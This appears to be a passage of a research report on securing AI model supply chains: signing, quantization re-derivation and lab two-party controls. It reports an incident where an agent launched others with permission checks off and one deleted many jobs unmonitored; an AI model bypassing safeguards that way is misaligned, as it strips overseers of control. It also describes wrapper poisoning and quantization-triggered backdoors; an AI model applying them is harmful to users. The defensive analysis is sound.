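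Quarantine gives people a chance to supply what is missing. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and displays a message asking the team to convert it to a safe format or obtain a signature. If the company has a sandbox, it can load the checkpoint there first and block the checkpoint if it tries to contact an outside server.

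Tan and colleagues have not yet reported results. They plan to test the gate on a compromised software dependency, malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They also plan to measure how long the gate delays each model, how often it stops harmless ones, and how many quarantine records make clear what to do next.

The planned measure of coverage counts a step of an attack as covered if any of the gate's rules responds to it, so a gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score. The false alarm rate will better indicate whether a company could use the gate in practice.

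### What signing only the weights leaves open

In an application, code called a wrapper assembles the prompt, sends it to the model and formats the answer. Configuration files tell the wrapper how to do this. A company that signs the weights but not these files leaves an attacker an easy way to change what customers read.

In August 2026, Arif, Lou and Zheng demonstrated this on fifteen language and vision models in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They changed only the wrapper and its configuration file, not the models. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the configuration file contained two hashes. The wrapper altered the model's answer only if the marker and the wrapper's code matched those hashes. Someone inspecting either file alone would find little to object to.

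The alteration was harmless, such as a banner added to the answer. The same method could add a false disclaimer or reorder a list of recommendations. On the five models in the main test, the altered text appeared in 91% to 100% of answers. When the researchers signed the weights and packages but not the wrapper and configuration, it still appeared in 75% to 82%.

The drop in the rate is unexpected, since signing other files should not affect an unsigned wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute rates below 100% to differences in how programs displayed, parsed or filtered the answers. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how much partial signing helps. No check of the weights can detect the attack, because the wrapper runs after the model has finished.

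Arif and colleagues say that signing everything, including the wrapper and the configuration, blocks the attack. This follows from how signatures work rather than from their measurements. It holds when a trusted publisher signs clean files and somebody alters them later. In the attack they describe, however, a malicious developer republishes a trusted model with a new wrapper and can sign the whole bundle too. The user would then have to notice that the signer was not the original publisher.

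OMS covers every file in the model's directory, so a producer who follows it will also sign the chat template. This is useful because researchers have already built backdoors that sit entirely in chat templates. But the payment company's wrapper is probably in its own source repository, outside any model directory. The company has to protect the wrapper with code review and build provenance, and have the server check it together with the model.

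### Why the original signature does not cover a quantized copy

Many people who run a model on their own computers download a smaller, quantized copy, often from a third party, instead of the files its maker signed.

Suppose a block of four weights is 0.12, −0.31, 0.05 and 0.28. A quantizer picks a scale, say 0.04, divides each weight by it and rounds. It stores the scale and the codes 3, −8, 1 and 7, each of which fits in four bits. When the model runs, the program multiplies each code by the scale and gets 0.12, −0.32, 0.04 and 0.28, close to the original weights. A scale of 0.041 would give the same codes but change the file's hash, because the file also stores the scale.

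GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, uses more elaborate versions of this. For many types of GGUF file, the quantizer searches for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block. It may weight the most important errors more heavily using an importance matrix, a file of statistics collected by running the model on sample text.

When a third party quantizes a signed model, the original signature doesn't match the new file. The third party could sign the quantized copy, but that signature would only identify who published it. It wouldn't show whether the publisher had added a backdoor.

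A user can check the conversion by repeating it and comparing the bytes. This method, called re-derivation, borrows from reproducible builds. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one Debian release pass such a test. Reaching that figure took about a decade, during which developers removed differences that don't matter, such as timestamps, and recorded the build environment so that others could recreate it.

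### An attempt to re-derive popular models

Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. They checked whether each one recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, including the original weights, the version of the quantization program, any importance matrix, and the program's build environment.

None of the 198 did, but GGUF has no field for the build environment, so every file was bound to fail that part. The researchers also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write, and found that 19 gave the version of the quantization program. For 148 repositories, the original weights and any importance matrix were available, if the weights of the declared parent model count as the original. The main thing missing was therefore information about the conversion.

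They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. Each repository supplied a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of a Qwen model. They could reproduce only one of the eight using the model card alone. Two settings missing from the cards explained nearly all the failures.

The missing recipe listed the precision of each part of the model. The publisher had kept some parts at higher precision than in the standard recipe suggested by a label such as "Q4_K_M". The verifier can read the actual recipe from the published file's header.

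Floating-point contraction was the other missing setting. It determines whether a processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. For example, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.0201. With three significant digits, a processor that rounds this to 1.02 before subtracting 1.02 gets 0, while one that rounds only at the end gets 0.0001. A difference this small can change which scale the search selects.

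| What the verifier used | Matches on x86, of 8 | Matches on ARM, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card only | 1 | 1 |
| Model card and recipe | 7 | 2 |
| Model card and recipe, with contraction off | 7 | 5 |

The recipe was enough on x86, the processor family used in most servers, because contraction was off by default there, whereas it was on for ARM processors. Two of the remaining ARM failures came from blocks containing only zeros, which x86 and ARM store as different bytes with the same meaning.

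One 4-bit file matched on neither. The publisher had made it with an older version of the program, which adapts itself to the machine that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one. Other existing files may have the same problem, because a publisher who didn't record the settings at the time may no longer know them.

Results were similar for a model from IBM's Granite family. With the card alone, 263 of the 363 parts of its 4-bit version matched, and with the recipe all of them did. But the same publisher also made that file, so the study doesn't show how many of the other 194 repositories in the sample a patient verifier could reproduce.

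The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai ran one model on the sample text its publisher had used, and none of the 186 entries in the resulting matrix exactly matched the publisher's. The differences were typically about 0.005%, but they changed 141 of the model's 335 parts after quantization. Publishers therefore have to supply the matrix itself, along with its hash.

The other fixes have little downside. Turning contraction off made perplexity 0.06% worse on the model tested, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make this change in llama.cpp, the program that made these files, was still open in September 2026. Liu and Tsai suggest that quantizers sign a list of everything they used. Volunteers could then repeat the conversions and record the results in a public log, so that ordinary users wouldn't have to repeat them. SLSA provenance already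 has places for the importance matrix and the build settings, but doesn't require either.

### What a match proves

A match proves that an honest conversion of the stated inputs produces the published weights, but those inputs could still be unsafe.

| What happened | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|
| The quantizer tampered with the weights, and the verifier can recreate the build settings | A mismatch, which reveals the tampering |
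| The quantizer tampered with the weights, but the settings are unknown | A mismatch, which an honest file could also produce |
| The quantizer used a harmful importance matrix | A match |
| The original weights were already malicious | A match |
| Someone altered the chat template inside the GGUF file | A match, if the verifier compares only the weights |

The last row applies to the study's own test. A GGUF file holds the weights, tokenizer and chat template, but Liu and Tsai compared only the weights because the program writes local file paths into the rest of the file. A real verification service would have to check the chat template separately.

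In the Mind the Gap attack, the attacker prepares weights that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized. Anyone who quantizes these weights honestly will produce the same harmful file, so re-deriving the file from the original weights will not expose the attack.

If a verifier can't get an exact match and accepts a close one instead, tampering can go undetected. Liu and Tsai measured how much untampered copies of a model differ. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, their statistical test had to allow for so much of this variation that an attacker could make up to about two million small, scattered changes without detection. A careful attacker needs far fewer changes. By slightly adjusting the numbers that represent a single word, the researchers got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the test did not detect the change. The attack worked on two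 of the three prompts they tried.

Checking a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. A 7-billion-weight model has about 27 million blocks of the size Liu and Tsai consider. If an attacker alters 100 of them, the verifier has to re-derive roughly 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one, so repeating the whole conversion is simpler.

The payment company can avoid much of this by quantizing Harbor itself. It checks the lab's signature on the original, runs the conversion as a recorded build, signs the result and sets its deployment gate to accept only the result's hash. It then doesn't have to trust a stranger's copy or guess the settings used to make it. It should still run its safety tests on the quantized model as well as the original, since an attack like the one in Mind the Gap shows up only after conversion.

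## What AI developers and standards bodies require

When the payment company checks the lab's signature on Harbor, it relies on controls inside the lab that it cannot see. In July 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Frontier Model Security*, which calls two-party control "necessary" and recommends it for all systems that companies use to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models.

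### Access and changes in the 2023 statement

Under Anthropic's definition of two-party control, nobody has standing access to the most important production systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. This is two-party authorization of access, so a coworker who lets an engineer into the training cluster to restart a stalled run hasn't approved any changes the engineer makes there.

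Anthropic's examples include both kinds of control. A two-key vault restricts access, while the review rules from manufacturing and finance restrict what people do once they have access.

Anthropic relies on SLSA and on the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) from NIST, the US standards agency, to control changes. Neither required a second reviewer for every change at the time. SLSA had postponed its source requirements, and the SSDF mentions approval by a code owner only as one example of how to protect code. Read literally, the 2023 statement would let one engineer merge a change alone, even at a lab that followed both frameworks and strictly controlled access.

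Anthropic wanted governments to write both practices into contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. It pointed out that software companies had invested heavily in meeting the SSDF after a 2021 executive order on federal purchasing. Anthropic expected such contract terms to work almost like a general regulation, because many AI developers rent computers from US cloud providers.

The statement also claims that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical to building software and then deploying it". This is fair for the end of the pipeline, where a model is a set of files that a company can hash, sign and check. It is also fair if the goal is the one Anthropic gives, a chain of custody linking a deployed model to its developer, since a signature can provide that link.

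The claim is much weaker for the earlier stages. Reviewers can't read a dataset or a checkpoint the way they read code, and a training run is harder to isolate and repeat than a compilation. Research code also tends to stay outside the shared repositories where review happens, as Anthropic later found with its own code. Its other description of the two frameworks, "largely translatable", is more accurate.

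### What Anthropic says it has in place

In October 2024, Anthropic planned mandatory review of production code and provenance metadata for software packages, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company called these plans non-binding.

Many of the controls took effect in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. This was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its protections for models that might help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as biological ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls in outline. Four of them bear most directly on tampering:

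- **Access to weights.** An employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically.
- **Code changes.** In repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires signed commits, assigns teams to own critical files, and requires "additional reviews on some changes".
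- **Software on employees' devices.** The devices run only programs on an approved list.
- **Builds.** The build pipeline checks signatures, using the SLSA framework.

Anthropic refers only to "some changes", which is well short of every change, although it may already have required one ordinary review for the rest. It doesn't give a SLSA level for its builds or its source code, so a reader can't tell whether the pipeline isolates builds from one another. It says Claude helps to review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, which amounts to reviewing by risk. Its controls evidently had exceptions and bypasses, because it lists "resolving and reducing" them among its next tasks.

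By February 2026 the coverage was wider, or at least Anthropic described it more fully. In a risk report that month, Anthropic said that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, which contain most of the significant code for model development and infrastructure but only some of the research code. A Claude model also checks whether each proposed change does what it is supposed to do.

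That description does not specify who the human reviewer must be, so it may allow engineers to approve changes they asked Claude to write. This matters more now because Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into production, according to a later risk report covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic acknowledges that people are poor at checking an agent's work as it happens. Its coding tool, Claude Code, asks users to approve any command they haven't allowed in advance. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Most users had also set the tool to accept code changes automatically. These approvals happen on an employee's machine, before any code review.

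A later incident shows how an agent can bypass such controls. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an employee giving an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start others with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because none of the agents were monitored. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

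### The insiders whom the policy leaves out

Eight days before announcing its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the list of people those protections had to stop. Its policy classifies insiders as basic or sophisticated according to their permissions, not their skill. Basic insiders can't get into systems that process model weights, while sophisticated insiders have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access.

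Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, a change Anthropic calls minor.

The AI safety researcher who gave the example of a randomly chosen inspector disagreed. Outsiders didn't know how many employees the exclusion covered, and the researcher thought it could be a large share of the technical staff. The policy still promised protection against organized cybercriminals, who often break in by taking over an insider's account. The timing also suggested that Anthropic might not have met its old standard, though the researcher accepted that the company could have complied in other ways. The researcher also considered other companies' commitments worse.

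According to the researcher, Anthropic answered that theft of the model adds little to the risk of amateurs making weapons. The researcher replied that somebody might steal a valuable model for other reasons and let it spread. When Anthropic announced the new protections, it said it would keep working on defences against more sophisticated insiders.

The researcher's strongest objection seems to be the one about stolen accounts. Two-party authorization exists largely to limit what one account can do, and anyone who can request access to the weights is by definition a sophisticated insider. Anthropic therefore uses the control without promising that it will stop the people it applies to. Anthropic's answer also covers only theft, but an employee who quietly alters a checkpoint or a dataset can do harm even if nobody steals the model.

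In a second dispute, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage but could not protect the weights from executives at its cloud providers, who can reach the machines that store them. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy didn't cover such people because they counted as insiders. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while other readers had assumed 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies were authorized to access the weights. He had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with that authorization, and said that after asking around he still didn't know why the policy used broader wording.

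Anthropic's February 2026 report is still inconsistent about which insiders it excludes. One appendix excludes those with persistent access to systems that process weights, and another also excludes those who can request temporary access. Under strict two-party control nobody has persistent access, so the first definition would exclude almost no one, while the second would exclude everybody who works with the weights.

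On either definition, sophisticated insiders remain outside the scope of ASL-3. Anthropic says that defending against them would take more security investment than it has made so far. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report keeps this exclusion and adds that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

Anthropic now treats stronger insider controls as a goal for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that, once AI can do the work of top research teams, developers restrain even malicious employees with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. The published summaries of the policy's three later revisions, up to May 2026, list no change to the treatment of insiders.

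Anthropic's own plan relies more on detection. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by employees or AI systems. By July 2027, it aims to harden its systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. Central records could show that someone altered a dataset, which an access log alone might not. But they would show this only after the change was made, and only if the person who made it couldn't turn off the recording.

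### What other developers have said

OpenAI described its security for research systems in June 2024. More than one person must approve access to storage containing model weights, and more than one must approve merging code into the branch used to deploy its research infrastructure. The second rule is closer to two-party review than anything in Anthropic's 2023 statement. But it applies to infrastructure code, and a researcher could still change a dataset or a reward setting without touching that branch.

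The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework match dangerous capabilities to security levels devised by RAND, a US research institute, going as high as level 4 for AI that could fully automate AI research. A level describes how much protection the weights should have, but doesn't show whether a second person approved a change to the training data. Binary Authorization for Borg, Google's check on what may run in its data centres, does enforce review, but makes an exception for machine learning code under development.

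xAI's promise after the Grok incidents covers changes to prompts. None of these statements includes a commitment to two-party review of every change to data, training settings and weights.

### What the standards ask for

NIST adapted the SSDF to AI in SP 800-218A, published in July 2024. It extends the framework's protection of code to training data, weights and configuration settings, and adds a practice of confirming the integrity of data before using it for training. SP 800-218A also recommends that developers track where a model and its components came from. It suggests protecting weights with measures such as hashes, signatures and multi-party authorization, in proportion to the risk. The SSDF itself suggests that a code owner approve changes made by others, but doesn't cover the owner's own changes. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 of the SSDF in December 2025.

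RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, level 3 criminal groups and insiders, and levels 4 and 5 increasingly determined operations by the most capable states. A developer therefore can't claim to have fully reached level 3 if its defenses don't cover employees with access to its weights. The levels concern theft, so a developer could reach a high one and still have poor records of how it trained a model. Many of the measures against theft, such as keeping weights on a few tightly controlled systems, also make tampering harder.

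The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to having legal force. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity, and they can use the code to show that they do. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should specify which attackers they are defending against, including insiders. They should also vet people who could read or alter unreleased weights, check training data for signs of tampering, and review software that can access the weights. A security team or an automated tool can do this software review, so the code does not require a second person to do it.

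Anthropic has signed the code, which requires signatories to plan for insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, which is hard to reconcile with that duty unless other controls cover them.

The Coalition for Secure AI focuses on evidence about the model itself. Its signing guidance has three stages. A producer first signs its models, then links the signatures to record how one artifact came from another, and finally adds structured attestations that software can check against a policy. The guidance would help the payment company identify Harbor and trace its inputs, but not find out how many people approved them.

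| Document | Binding? | Provenance | Insiders | Two-party review of every change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA Source level 4 | No | Signed history of each revision | No one person can change a protected branch alone | Yes, on protected branches |
| NIST SP 800-218A | No, unless a contract requires it | Track the origin of models and components | Least privilege; multi-party authorization as an option | No |
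| RAND security levels | No | Not the main subject | Covered from level 3 | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but backed by a legal duty | Check training data for tampering | Vetting, training and limits on access | No |
| Coalition for Secure AI signing guidance | No | Signatures, then linked records and attestations | Sign early, before an insider can alter the model | No |
| Anthropic's policy and safeguards | No | SLSA build pipeline, level not stated | Basic insiders only | No |

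No document in the table requires a second person for every change that can affect a model. SLSA's top source level is the only entry with a "yes", but it covers only source code, so a lab could meet it and still let one person replace a dataset in a storage bucket.

### What an outsider can check

A signature on a published model is the easiest claim to test, because anyone can download the files and compare the hashes. Customers can't do this for Claude or other models offered only as a service, because they never receive the files. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether answers on its live service came from a particular set of weights. If Anthropic opened such a check to customers, they could detect a swapped model, but they would still need other evidence of how Anthropic had trained the approved one.

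Claims about approvals are harder to check because the evidence is in internal logs. Anthropic has certificates for general security standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which require an outside auditor. These certificates are good evidence that a company has a security programme and follows it, but a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell what share of training code had a second reviewer or how often administrators turned off the review requirement.

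Anthropic's own reports contain more detail, but they omit some important details. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic redacted part of its description of two-party control for public safety reasons. In August, according to ai.rud.is, it listed ten security controls and redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it means readers know that two-party control exists without knowing whether it has a serious exception. The admissions in these reports are easier to believe than the assurances, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident.

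Outside reviewers can sometimes see material that is redacted from public reports. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, used an unredacted copy of an earlier report about Claude Opus 4.6 for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. Such a review tests whether the company's argument is sound, given what the company has chosen to write down. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and, according to ai.rud.is, found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The same method would suit change controls. For example, a tester with an ordinary engineer's account could try to merge a harmless, marked change without anyone else's approval, or start a training job with an unapproved dataset.

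Anthropic's policy does not guarantee a test like that. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It must commission a fuller external review when a report has significant redactions and covers models that could greatly speed up AI research. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to request one. The Trust had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web. Anthropic has more recently committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access than outside reviewers usually get.

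A lab could make some of this evidence public without revealing its code. For each model, it could publish the training record's hash and a signed source verification summary for the commit used in the training run. An auditor could then confirm that the hashes match the internal records, count the changes that had two human approvals, and list every override. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor and the source control system that issued the summaries. If the lab runs that system, the auditor needs to find out who can administer it, because a single administrator could issue a false summary with a valid signature.
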